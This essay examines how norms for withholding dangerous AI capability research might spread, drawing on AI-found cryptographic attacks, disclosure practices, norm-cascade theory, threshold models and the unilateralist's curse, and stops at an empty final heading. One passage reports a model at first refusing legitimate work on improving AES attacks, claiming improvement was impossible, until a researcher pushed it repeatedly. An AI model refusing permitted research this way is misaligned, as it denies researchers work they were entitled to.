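# How norms for withholding dangerous AI capability research might spread among researchers and labs

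## What researchers would be asked to withhold, and why openness is the default

A withholding norm, in artificial intelligence (AI) research, is a shared expectation that researchers should keep certain findings, methods or trained models from the public, release them late, or release them only to some people. It becomes visible when someone breaks it and colleagues disapprove or ask for an excuse. The case for such a norm starts from the fact that AI is dual-use, meaning that the same result can serve beneficial and harmful ends, while the case against it starts from the existing expectation that scientists publish their work. Physicists, virologists, cryptographers and software security researchers have all tried at some point to restrict what their own fields published, and their experience is the main evidence on whether AI researchers and companies could do the same.

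In 2026, the AI company Anthropic had to decide what to disclose, to whom and when, after its model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Computers use such schemes to check that a message or website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard meant to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. An Anthropic researcher had set the model to look for weaknesses in it, and after about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 in usage costs, the model had an attack that halved the scheme's effective key size. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company told HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies to US government and industry partners, and published the full attack with demonstration code on 28 July.

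Publishing was a fairly easy decision because nobody had deployed HAWK and the standards contest existed to expose such flaws. Anthropic left open what researchers should do if a model broke a system already in use. That question became practical within months, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that they had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, had told the US government, and would not publish their methods.

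### What a lab can hold back

The least a lab can withhold is the fact that a capability exists. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, call the danger of revealing it an attention hazard. For example, news that criminals could use voice cloning for phishing may reach criminals who had not thought of it. Even without instructions, people can learn from such news what to look for. Anthropic's second cryptographic result suggests how much this can help. Claude was asked to improve on known attacks against a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, and at first refused on the grounds that improvement was impossible. A researcher had to push it repeatedly to search for new ideas, and after about a week it had an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. A rival who already knew that a better attack existed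 would start without that doubt. A lab cannot take back such an announcement, and keeping quiet protects the fact only until someone else tests a comparable model.

A method is the account of how to get a result, and once it is published, readers can't be made to forget it. Some methods are much easier than others to rebuild from hints. Earlier work had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain hidden symmetry in the mathematics underlying HAWK could attack the scheme, but nobody knew whether finding one was feasible. Once a specialist learns that it is, much of the remaining work is routine. A recipe for training a large model is harder for others to use, since they also need the data and the computing power.

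Code and data matter mostly to people with less skill. A competent team can often rewrite a program from a good paper, so withholding the program stops only those who could not do that or would not bother. Ovadya and Whittlestone note that researchers could generate fairly convincing synthetic faces for well over a year before websites let anyone do it without expertise, and that the faces could readily be used to create fake accounts. By contrast, Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expression in live video, had existed for three years without anyone building an easy product from it, which in their view made harmful use vastly less likely. They call the movement from idea to easy tool an "access ratchet" because wider access generally cannot be undone.

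Current AI models consist largely of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Training a leading model takes enormous computing resources, but the result is a set of files that anyone can copy. Whoever has the files can run the model on their own machines, if these are powerful enough, and can modify it, including by removing the developer's safeguards. A developer that keeps the weights private and lets customers send requests to its servers can watch for misuse, cut off users or withdraw the model, but it loses these controls once the files are public.

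Rebuilding a withheld model is expensive, but outsiders can get something as good in several ways. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, lists independent development, theft, leaks, access bought through intermediaries, releases by competitors or foreign developers, and distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of the withheld one. His model assigns each route a constant yearly rate of success and adds the rates to get a total, λ. The chance that an outsider still has no adequate substitute after t years is then e^(−λt), and the average wait is 1/λ years. With his baseline value of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, the average wait is a little over a year, and about 15 per cent of them would still be waiting after two. For ordinary defenders he uses 0.70, which gives an average of 1.43 years and about 25 per cent. These values are assumptions rather than measurements,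 and the constant rates are a simplification. The model is more useful for its structure, which shows that withholding delays access, that every additional route shortens the delay, and that the people delayed longest need not be the dangerous ones. As one sign of how short the delay can be, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* relays the observation that OpenAI's publicly launched GPT-5.5 was on par with the restricted Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks.

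Researchers might also be asked to withhold discoveries that a model itself makes. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports thousands of serious software flaws, including a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The single run that found the bug cost under $50, but the whole search took a thousand runs and cost a little under $20,000. Anyone with a comparable model can repeat a search at that price. Unlike model weights, these discoveries can stop being dangerous. Once the maintainers have fixed a bug and users have installed the fix, the details are harmless and no longer need to be secret. A flaw in the mathematics of a cipher stays dangerous for longer, because users have to move to a different cipher.

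This division does not show where the dangerous material begins. Ovadya and Whittlestone note that two harmless pieces of research can combine into something harmful, and that a field often advances in steps so small that no single paper stands out as the one to withhold. Many general goals of AI research, such as convincing dialogue, can also be used directly for manipulation once someone achieves them.

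### From full publication to silence

In a companion paper, *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) break the release decision into content (what is released), timing (when) and distribution (to whom). Full publication restricts none of these. Anthropic came close to full publication with the AES attack, releasing the paper with a record of the model's reasoning at the point where it came up with the main idea.

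Delay restricts when research is published. In software security, it usually takes the form of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells whoever can fix a flaw and publishes after an agreed interval. Carlini and colleagues set a limit of 90 plus 45 days from the report. When they wrote in April 2026, more than 99 per cent of the flaws they had found were still unpatched, so they described many of them only in general terms and conceded that this made their claims hard to check. To partly remedy this, they published a cryptographic hash of each withheld document, a short string computed from the text. The hash doesn't reveal the document's contents, but once the document is published, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that they had that exact document in April. Staged release is another kind of delay, in which a developer releases smaller or weaker versions first and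 watches for misuse.

Redaction limits what a paper includes. For example, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people can manipulate AI search engines through public posts, reports its measurements but leaves out the templates for generating the posts and other tools that would make manipulation easier.

Restricted access controls who can use a model. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and other vendors of critical infrastructure. A developer can also restrict only some of a model's capabilities. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would release its Astra model broadly but at first reserve the model's strongest cybersecurity capabilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

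*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) ranks several of these options for research papers from most to least open. The first is to publish everything. The second is to publish with the dangerous prompts, weights or attack details removed, and the third is to share the work with vetted outsiders who try to replicate the result. Under the last option, researchers register that they are withholding something and why, then release it once the risk has fallen or defences exist.

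Saying nothing about a result is the most restrictive option. It gives the most protection while it lasts, but it is also the hardest to judge, because an outsider cannot tell whether a silent lab is holding back a dangerous result, guarding a trade secret, or has no such result at all. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) urged AI researchers to consider delaying or withholding some security-relevant findings. It also warned against using concerns about misuse as a cover for commercial motives, and asked anyone who adopted such practices to give their reasons in public. Silence also makes it harder for a norm to spread, because researchers cannot copy restraint that they never see.

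### Why scientists publish by default

*The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), by the American sociologist Robert Merton, is the classic description of science's expectation of openness. Merton identified four imperatives that scientists feel bound by and called one of them "communism", meaning common ownership. He argued that findings come out of social collaboration and belong to the community. Discoverers may have their names attached to a law or theory, but they get no special right to decide who uses it. He wrote that "secrecy is the antithesis of this norm."

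Merton's evidence was how scientists react when someone breaks the norm of openness. Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English chemist and physicist, left important discoveries unpublished, apparently out of modesty rather than for gain. Merton quotes the novelist Aldous Huxley, who admired Cavendish's genius but still felt he was "selfish and anti-social". Those are words for someone who has broken a rule, and Merton concluded that scientists condemn suppression even when it has no ulterior motive. Later sociologists disputed how well his scheme fits what scientists do, and some proposed counternorms, but it remains the usual starting point for describing what scientists praise and blame.

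Self-interest also favors openness. If recognition is the only property a scientist has in a discovery, the scientist must publish first to get it. Merton thought this explained the bitter disputes over priority throughout the history of science. He later wrote, in a 1961 work quoted by *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", meaning that if one person had not made a discovery, another would have. If he was right, a researcher who withholds a result usually just delays it and lets someone else get the credit.

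Publication also lets other people check the work and find mistakes the lab missed. Merton attributed the rarity of fraud in science to scrutiny by fellow experts rather than to any special honesty among scientists. AI-made discoveries depend heavily on that scrutiny. The HAWK attack is simple to verify, as *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out, because anyone with the code can watch it recover keys. The AES attack can't be run in practice, so checking it means checking an argument, and two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. A computer-checked proof helps in such cases, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the statement that matters.

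Machine learning researchers adopted the general norm of openness. They post papers online, often before peer review, and frequently share source code. Brundage and colleagues found in 2018 that the field's prevailing norms strongly favoured openness, which they credited with letting researchers build on one another's work. They observed that when people did hold results back, the reason was usually intellectual property, such as the fear that a competitor would publish the next result first. Researchers have also been ready to act together against a closed venue. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite the backlash against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that planned to put its papers behind a paywall, though that dispute was about paying for access, not about dangerous findings. They add that practice falls well short of full openness, since few researchers always publish a system that others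 can run, and many leave out the models, data or code needed for a straightforward replication.

### Norms, laws, contracts, policies and habits

The disapproval that Cavendish drew shows that withholding results violated a norm. The law can permit what a norm condemns. Merton cites an American case of 1897, *United States v. American Bell Telephone Co.*, in which the court held that someone who makes an invention "may withhold the knowledge of it from the public". Under that rule, Cavendish would have been within his rights, but his colleagues could still have disapproved of him just as much.

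A contract binds only those who sign it. If a lab shares weights with outside replicators on agreed disclosure terms, they owe the lab confidentiality, but someone who works out the same thing independently does not. A company policy applies only to that company, which can change it. In 2019, for example, Google said that it reviews research for potential abuse before making it available, but this did not oblige any other lab to do the same. A policy can help start a norm if other labs begin to expect the same of each other.

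Habit is the hardest of these to distinguish from a norm because both can lead to the same behaviour. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents built for hacking and found that 27 released their code or prompts and 27 did not. Only 44 per cent of the papers that withheld material acknowledged that their work was dual-use, compared with 70 per cent of those that released it. This suggests that many researchers were not following an early withholding norm, but probably held back for the ordinary reasons researchers do not share code and were not asked to explain. Some may have had safety reasons that they did not include in their papers.

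The better evidence of a norm is which choice people feel they have to justify. In 2018 that choice was withholding, and Brundage and colleagues stressed the benefits of openness before suggesting any exception to it. Eight years later, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* mostly defends the decision to publish in its section on dual-use risk. It argues that sellers of manipulation services already know the tricks, that defenders have more use for the numbers than attackers do, and that without the measurements nobody could tell how serious the problem is. It says in only a sentence or two that its tools are being withheld, as if that needed little defence.

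## How a new norm emerges, tips and spreads

If AI researchers feel less need to excuse withholding than they did in 2018, a new norm may be forming. The standard account of how norms develop comes from international relations. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) described a "life cycle" of three stages. A norm first emerges, then cascades, spreading quickly through a population, and finally its followers internalise it and obey it without debate. Finnemore and Sikkink wrote about states and took most of their examples from women's suffrage and the laws of war. They argued that different actors drive each stage for different reasons, and that many norms never get past the first.

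### Emergence: entrepreneurs and their platforms

New norms begin with people who campaign for them, whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs. One of their examples is Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 changed his life. He helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promoted the first Geneva Convention and its rule that armies treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral. Commanders regarded captured medics as spoils of war, so Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade them that protecting the wounded was compatible with their war aims.

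Campaigners can rarely force anyone to comply, so they rely on persuasion, much of which is choosing words. Opponents of female genital mutilation won little support while they called the practice "female circumcision", because many people approve of male circumcision. They gained support once they called it mutilation and presented it as violence against women. Similarly, people who want AI labs to withhold results can call this "responsible disclosure", which recalls an accepted practice in software security, or "secrecy", which is Merton's word for the opposite of scientific openness.

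Campaigning for a new norm can bring hardship, so Finnemore and Sikkink found it hard to explain many norm entrepreneurs without empathy, altruism or belief in an ideal. Suffragettes went on hunger strike and broke the windows of government buildings. A new norm competes with an old one, and its first supporters often look improper by the old standard. A lab that withholds a result in a field that expects publication faces a milder version of this problem, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it initially withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2. Still, entrepreneurs do not always act against their own interests. Suffragists believed that the vote served women's interests, but most women in the world did not agree at first. AI researchers earn credit by publishing, so a campaign for withholding would have to convince them that some publications could damage something they value more, such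 as public trust in their field.

Entrepreneurs also need an organisational platform, the body through which they act. Dunant's circle built its own. Others work through an existing body, whose staff and other aims affect which norms it will promote. At the World Bank, for example, many economists resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify the costs and benefits. Ecologists had more success in the Mediterranean, where they persuaded governments to create new clean-up agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists. In AI, platforms could include journals, conferences, companies and government agencies. A conference can reject a paper but cannot control what a company posts on its own website. A company can bind its own staff at once, but competitors may suspect that the norm it promotes is good for its sales.

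### The tipping point

Emergence ends when campaigners have won over enough adopters that others start to join mainly because so many already have. Women's suffrage is the best-documented case. Finnemore and Sikkink relied on a quantitative study by the sociologists Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan, who put the tipping point at 1930. Twenty countries gave women the vote between 1848, when campaigners met at Seneca Falls in New York, and 1930, and some 48 more did so in the next 20 years. Before 1930, countries adopted women's suffrage only under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but afterwards countries adopted it without such pressure.

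The ban on anti-personnel landmines spread much faster. By May 1997, 60 states supported it, and Finnemore and Sikkink report that 124 states "ratified" the Ottawa treaty that December. They must have meant "signed", because the treaty only opened for signature that month and came into force in March 1999, after the fortieth ratification. Signing declares a state's support but doesn't bind it to the treaty as ratification does. The rise from 60 to 124 therefore measures how quickly governments promised to give up mines, and a count of AI companies that had pledged to withhold dangerous findings would likewise measure only promises.

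Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively drew two hypotheses from these cases. One is that a norm rarely tips before about a third of all states have adopted it. The 20 states in 1930 and the 60 in May 1997 were each roughly a third of the states that existed at the time.

The other hypothesis is that it matters which states adopt the norm. Some are critical, meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. France and Britain both produced landmines, and their decision in mid-1997 to support the treaty banning them may well have helped set off the cascade. A country that neither made nor used landmines was not critical to the ban. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. But a norm can spread without every critical state, as the landmine ban did when the United States refused to join the treaty. American officials still felt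 obliged to explain why they needed mines in South Korea, which Finnemore and Sikkink took as a sign that they recognised the norm.

For AI, the idea of critical actors is more useful than the one-third rule. Unlike states, AI labs have no agreed list, and new ones can appear at any time, so nobody can say how many would make up a third. A pledge signed by hundreds of university departments would achieve little if none of them could train a leading model. The critical actors are those able to make the dangerous finding or train the dangerous model, and their number grows as the cost of doing so falls. A refusal may also do more damage to this norm than it did to the landmine ban, because one lab that publishes can undo the restraint of all the others.

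### Cascade and internalisation

After the tipping point, states that have adopted the norm press the others to adopt it. Some scholars describe this as contagion, but Finnemore and Sikkink thought the word too passive, because governments praise, criticise, reward and punish one another. Campaigners also keep working. After the first Geneva Convention, for example, the Red Cross helped states teach the new rules to their soldiers, and it collected and publicised reports of violations.

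Finnemore and Sikkink gave three motives for states to yield to this pressure. The first is legitimation. A government that others call a rogue loses trust abroad and may lose authority at home, because citizens judge their government partly by what other countries say. Second, states conform to show that they belong. Third, leaders want esteem, including self-esteem, and campaigners exploit this by publicising gaps between what leaders say and do. The evidence for conformity and esteem comes largely from psychology. In some experiments, people made statements that were objectively wrong rather than disagree with their group. Finnemore and Sikkink conceded that generalising from individuals to states is difficult. That caveat matters less for a norm among researchers, who are individuals and whose careers depend on their peers' opinion of them.

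A norm usually has to be written into specific rules before it cascades. Written rules make clear what counts as a violation and help others coordinate their response. Women's suffrage was an exception. It spread similarly in Latin America, which had a regional commission on women's issues from 1928, and in places without one.

A few norms, such as women's right to vote and medics' immunity in war, become so widely accepted that hardly anyone debates them. Professional training is a major reason, because it passes on values along with technique. Doctors learn to value life above all else, for example, while soldiers learn to sacrifice it for certain strategic goals. Habit also helps, because people who repeatedly work together come to trust one another without thinking about it. AI researchers would have internalised a withholding norm if students writing their first papers removed hazardous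 details as routinely as they listed their references. The norm would then be hard to detect, since nobody would bother to explain the omissions.

### Conditions for success, and how AI withholding meets them

Finnemore and Sikkink also collected hypotheses about which norms succeed. One is that actors insecure about their standing adopt new norms most eagerly. Amy Gurowitz, for instance, argued that Japan was more open than Germany to international refugee norms because it was less sure of its position as a political leader. Such insecurity should encourage withholding among companies that present themselves as careful, since critics can easily embarrass a company that restricts one model for safety reasons and then releases the next carelessly. It has the opposite effect on academics and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, because their peers admire them for sharing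 and they could lose standing by holding back.

Norms also spread more easily when actors whom others regard as successful hold them. Almost all the early leaders on women's suffrage were Western states, although the first, New Zealand, Australia and Finland, acted ten to twenty years before the United States and Britain. Norms for withholding AI research have this advantage, because Anthropic and OpenAI are among the most prominent labs and both have withheld methods for attacking cryptography and limited access to their models' strongest hacking abilities.

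Clear, specific norms tend to be more effective than ambiguous ones, which is a disadvantage for a rule like "Do not publish dangerous capability findings." Following it requires judging what is dangerous, to whom and for how long, whereas a state can tell fairly easily whether it is using landmines. A narrower rule would work better, such as not publishing a working attack on a program before its maintainers have issued a fix, because researchers can readily agree on what that means.

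Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argued that norms spread especially well across cultures if they protect innocent or vulnerable people from bodily harm and the causal chain from the act to the injury is short. Landmine campaigners could show photographs of the injured. The temperance movement shared many organisers with the campaigns for women's suffrage and against slavery, but it never reached a tipping point. Norms against drinking and smoking grew stronger much later, when the harm to unborn children and to people breathing second-hand smoke became widely known.

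Before most AI findings can cause harm, someone has to read the paper, build a tool, decide to use it and get past the victim's defences. The damage from a cyberattack is also often to money or data rather than to people. Both points count against the spread of a general withholding norm, though less so for findings that would help someone make a pathogen. The hypothesis that the nature of the harm affects whether a norm spreads is disputed. Richard Price, who studied the taboo on chemical weapons, argued that they were no more terrible than other weapons that states continued to permit, so the nature of the harm could not explain the ban.

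Price thought that the older prohibition on poison had helped to sustain the chemical weapons taboo. A new norm is more likely to spread if people can see it as an extension of one they already accept, although its supporters usually have to make that connection for them. Withholding research conflicts with the expectation that scientists publish, which is a serious disadvantage, but in cybersecurity it can be presented as an extension of coordinated disclosure. Like the points about clarity and bodily harm, this suggests that a few narrow norms, on unpatched software flaws or on pathogens, are more likely to spread than a general norm.

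The last condition is a shock. Wars and depressions can discredit the ideas that people associate with the losing side or blame for the failure, which gives alternatives an opening. In AI research, a shock could favour either publication or withholding. An attack that investigators traced to a published AI method could discredit open publication. If a method that a lab had kept secret turned out to contain a disastrous flaw that outside experts would have caught, the shock would discredit withholding instead.

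### From states to scientists and firms

The model's origins give some support for applying it to people and companies. Finnemore and Sikkink took the term "norm cascade" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on norms within societies, and they thought the way Southern gentlemen in the United States gave up duelling might hold lessons for international politics. Finnemore later applied the concept well beyond states in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (Finnemore and Hollis, 2016), which discusses norms for software developers, internet providers and hardware manufacturers. Finnemore and Hollis break a norm into four elements: the group it applies to, the behaviour it requires, the basis on which people consider that behaviour proper, and the shared expectation that members will comply.

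A norm affects only people who identify with the group it addresses. Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, gives the example of actors who are influenced more by norms promoted by the United Nations than by those of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, because they identify with the UN. This makes norms difficult in AI, where the people who could publish a dangerous capability may not all identify with the same group. They include company engineers, academics and hobbyists who modify downloaded models. An engineer at a large lab may care a lot about what colleagues at rival labs think, while a hobbyist may not care at all. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests that theories of norms may need refining because networks of programmers, some of them informal, have strongly influenced the norms around several AI technologies.

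Firms also have customers, investors and regulators to consider. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983, reprinted 2000) is the classic explanation of why they nonetheless come to resemble one another. It describes three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from the organisations a firm depends on and from society's expectations. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy one another when they are unsure what to do. Normative pressure comes from the professions, through shared training and networks.

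Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, describes one of the cases behind the idea. WNET, a public television station in New York, relied on government money and faced deep budget cuts, so it had reason not to upset its critics in Washington. It had many small, autonomous departments, but consultants recommended a more top-down structure to make it seem modern, and it ended up looking like any other broadcaster.

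All three pressures could spread withholding among AI labs. A government that buys a lab's services can ask it to keep certain findings private. This is probably the strongest pressure, but a lab that complies for the sake of a contract may not have accepted a norm. Labs also have good reason to copy one another, because nobody knows exactly how dangerous a given finding is, and following a leading competitor's release policy is easier to defend than inventing one. Researchers who change employers take their expectations with them. However, DiMaggio and Powell were explaining why organisations become similar in structure, and a lab could set up a publication review board because its competitors had one and then let the board approve everything.

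The same pressures can also make organisations less alike. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, points out that powerful actors do not always want others to resemble them. Colonial powers, for example, gave their subjects different political rights from those of citizens at home. Beckert adds competition as a fourth mechanism and argues that all four can produce similarity or difference, depending on the conditions. In AI, a lab that trails the leaders might attract users by releasing what the leaders withhold. The industry could then settle into two camps with different norms, and neither camp would adopt the other's.

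### Objections to the model

The life cycle model has influenced most later research on norms, much of which criticises it. One criticism, made in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* (2015), is that the early studies mostly examined norms that had spread and paid little attention to the people who resisted them. The paper calls these defenders of the status quo "antipreneurs" and argues that they have significant advantages when the existing norm is entrenched. One of its examples is a campaign for global labour standards. Opponents, mainly in developing countries, described the standards as a new form of protectionism, and the campaign largely failed. In AI, openness is the entrenched norm, and its defenders can similarly argue that withholding protects the companies that are already ahead.

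Finnemore and Sikkink could reply that they never treated success as inevitable and that they discussed temperance as a failure. Finnemore and Hollis went further and wrote that failure "may even be the dominant outcome" for norms in cybersecurity. But without a count of failed campaigns, we don't know how often norms fail. We can learn from the histories of suffrage and landmines how a norm can spread, but very little about the odds for a new one.

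The model also doesn't predict when a norm will tip. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledged that nobody had explained why norms tip or how to predict when they will. Scholars located the one-third threshold by looking back at norms that had already spread, so a campaign that reaches a third today can't be sure its norm will tip. A norm can also spread suddenly for reasons other than peer pressure. Several countries gave women the vote around the end of the Second World War, when they were replacing their governments or constitutions anyway. Better evidence of peer pressure is that countries began to adopt women's suffrage without a strong movement at home, and a similar test would work for AI. If labs with no internal advocates of withholding began to withhold research because other labs did, the norm would probably have tipped.

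A third criticism is that the model treats a norm as fixed, something people either adopt or reject. Orchard and Wiener (2023), in *Norms and Norm Contestation*, object to this "stability assumption" because people keep arguing about what a norm means after they have accepted it. In 2008, after a cyclone struck Myanmar and its government limited foreign aid, the French foreign minister proposed invoking the "responsibility to protect" to deliver aid without the government's consent. That doctrine concerns protecting people from mass atrocities, and most other governments accepted it but disagreed that it covered a natural disaster. AI labs could similarly agree to withhold dangerous findings but disagree about whether a particular finding was dangerous.

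Finnemore has largely accepted this point. In her work with Hollis, norms are continuing processes whose meaning changes as people apply them to new cases. Bernstein, Glas and Laurence (2025), in *Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics*, keep the concept of a norm but separate it from practice, arguing that either can change without the other. They observe that most outsiders think UN peacekeeping has changed markedly over the decades, including the rules on when peacekeepers may use force, while the people doing the work often describe it as continuous. A lab's staff could likewise publish more and more under a policy whose wording stayed the same. The policy itself may also loosen. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) proposes checking for this by comparing successive versions of labs' safety policies, but it has not yet established that it is happening.

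## Why a single holdout can defeat a withholding norm

Finnemore and Sikkink could not explain why a norm tips when it does. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) introduced a simple sociological model of the mechanism, using a riot as the example. Each person has a threshold, which is the share of the crowd that must already have joined before they will. A person's threshold is where the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks, and it varies because some people have more to lose from an arrest than others.

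Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people, each with a threshold for how many others must riot before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The crowds differ by only one person, yet a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

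Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. If a share r(t) has joined by time t, the share at the next step is r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when F(r) = r. The first crowd reaches that point only when everyone has joined, while the second reaches it at one person. Similarly, most AI researchers might be willing to withhold dangerous findings if a few respected colleagues did so first, yet still publish because nobody has a low enough threshold to be second. A survey of their average opinion would not reveal this gap in thresholds.

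The threshold model probably exaggerates how fragile cascades are. It assumes that people never act before their threshold is reached or hesitate afterwards, as Macy and Evtushenko (2020) pointed out in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. They ran simulations in which people sometimes did both, with an average error rate of about 3 per cent in one version. Most of the unpredictability disappeared, because someone eventually acted early and filled the gap that would have stopped the cascade. Random behaviour could even start a cascade in a group that had no instigator.

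*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 194 people, recruited online and divided into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired participants at random and showed both partners the same photograph of a face. Each typed a name for it, and they earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own and their partner's choices, but every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who kept using a different name.

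In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, only 6 per cent of the other participants, on average, were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with between 25 and 31 per cent confederates, at least 72 per cent of the others were using it. In one comparison, one extra confederate made the difference between failure and success. Centola and colleagues cautioned that 25 per cent is not a universal figure. Their participants had no reason to prefer one name over the other, apart from the money they earned by matching, whereas researchers have built careers on publishing.

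### Why secrecy needs nearly everyone

A single lab can defeat a withholding norm because one publication gives the finding to everybody, including people in places where every lab has kept quiet. Other norms can work without everyone following them. In the naming game, a new convention works as soon as the majority uses it. Women's suffrage did not even need a majority of countries, since women in New Zealand could vote whatever other governments did. A lab that publishes by mistake also cannot undo it at the next step, unlike people in Macy and Evtushenko's simulations, who could change back.

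The incentives differ too. A participant who kept using the old name lost money as more partners switched, but a lab that refuses to withhold may gain as others stop publishing, because it has fewer rivals for the credit. To deter that lab, disapproval from other labs has to outweigh a reward that grows as the norm spreads.

A small model shows how much the last few adopters matter. Suppose nine labs can make a dangerous finding. Labs that adopt the norm never publish it, while each of the others independently publishes at a constant rate of 0.5 a year. The rates add up, as in Commey's model of access to withheld AI systems. With k non-adopters, the probability that the finding stays secret for t years is e^(−0.5kt), and it stays secret for 2/k years on average.

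| Adopters | Non-adopters | Chance the secret survives a year | Average time to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1% | 2.7 months |
| 3 | 6 | 5% | 4 months |
| 6 | 3 | 22% | 8 months |
| 7 | 2 | 37% | 1 year |
| 8 | 1 | 61% | 2 years |
| 9 | 0 | 100% | Never |

Finnemore and Sikkink thought norms might begin to tip once a third of actors had adopted them. Here, three adopters out of nine delay publication by only about six weeks. The first adopter adds ten days to the average wait, the eighth adds a year, and the ninth removes the remaining risk. The rate of 0.5 is invented, but any constant rate gives the same pattern.

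The first lab to withhold research therefore gives up credit for it and adds very little safety, unless its example persuades others. One solution would be a pledge that takes effect only when every capable lab has signed, much as the landmine treaty came into force only after forty ratifications. But then any lab could block the pledge by refusing to sign.

Independence means that one lab's chance of publishing does not depend on what the others do or find. But labs use similar methods and often reach similar results at about the same time, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the cryptographic weaknesses they found. If six non-adopters were so alike that they would all publish on the same day, they would count as one lab. The secret would then have a 61 per cent chance of surviving the year whether six remained or one, and only the last adoption would help. Early adopters would achieve more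 than the table shows, however, if their example made the remaining labs hesitate to publish.

The model also leaves out leaks by adopters and the arrival of new labs. A norm that covers every capable lab today may not do so next year, and each new lab that can make the finding and would publish it adds 0.5 to the rate.

### When all the labs mean well

Holdouts may be careful and well-meaning. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which everyone wants what is best for the world and any member can act alone. Each member estimates the value of acting, with some error. If acting would be harmful, most members may realise this, but the most optimistic one goes ahead and decides for everybody. This is the unilateralist's curse, which resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder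 has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

Let V be the true value of publishing a finding, and suppose that V is negative. A lab wrongly favours publication if its error is large enough to make its estimate of V positive. If each lab has probability p of making this mistake, the chance that at least one of N labs makes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Bostrom and colleagues took the case where V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, which makes p about 16 per cent. The chance of a mistaken publication is then about 50 per cent with four labs and 79 per cent with nine. So even if all nine labs sincerely accepted that they should withhold dangerous findings, at least one would probably publish this one because it judged the finding safe.

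Someone outside the labs can also defeat a withholding norm by publishing. Bostrom and colleagues write that until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, then pieced the mechanism together and published it. They thought that nuclear secrecy fuelled the Cold War by keeping the public from scrutinising policy, and they decided that the benefit of publishing outweighed the harm of helping other countries build the weapon.

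Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" as a remedy, under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. The obvious way to follow it is to share evidence and talk. But labs may not know who else has the finding, and describing it to them could be dangerous. They may also still disagree after a full discussion.

A lab can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by asking what it would believe if it learned that every other lab had decided against publishing. Sensible bidders do something similar when they bid less than they think an item is worth. In one worked example, a lab that would normally publish whenever its estimate was above zero should publish only if its estimate is at least 0.54 when one other lab could publish, and at least 1 when three others could. Finally, a lab can defer to the group's decision, even if it still thinks the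 group is wrong.

These remedies don't always favour secrecy. If any member of a review board can block a paper, the most pessimistic member decides for everyone, and the board will withhold too much. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, and give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* admits that history does not clearly support its principle, and a critical essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, uses that admission against it. This is a serious objection to conformity as a general rule, since some valuable discoveries came from people who ignored their colleagues' advice. The objection is weaker for findings that could help build a weapon, because a group that wrongly withholds one delays its benefits but can still publish it later, while publication cannot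 be undone.

### Fission research in 1939

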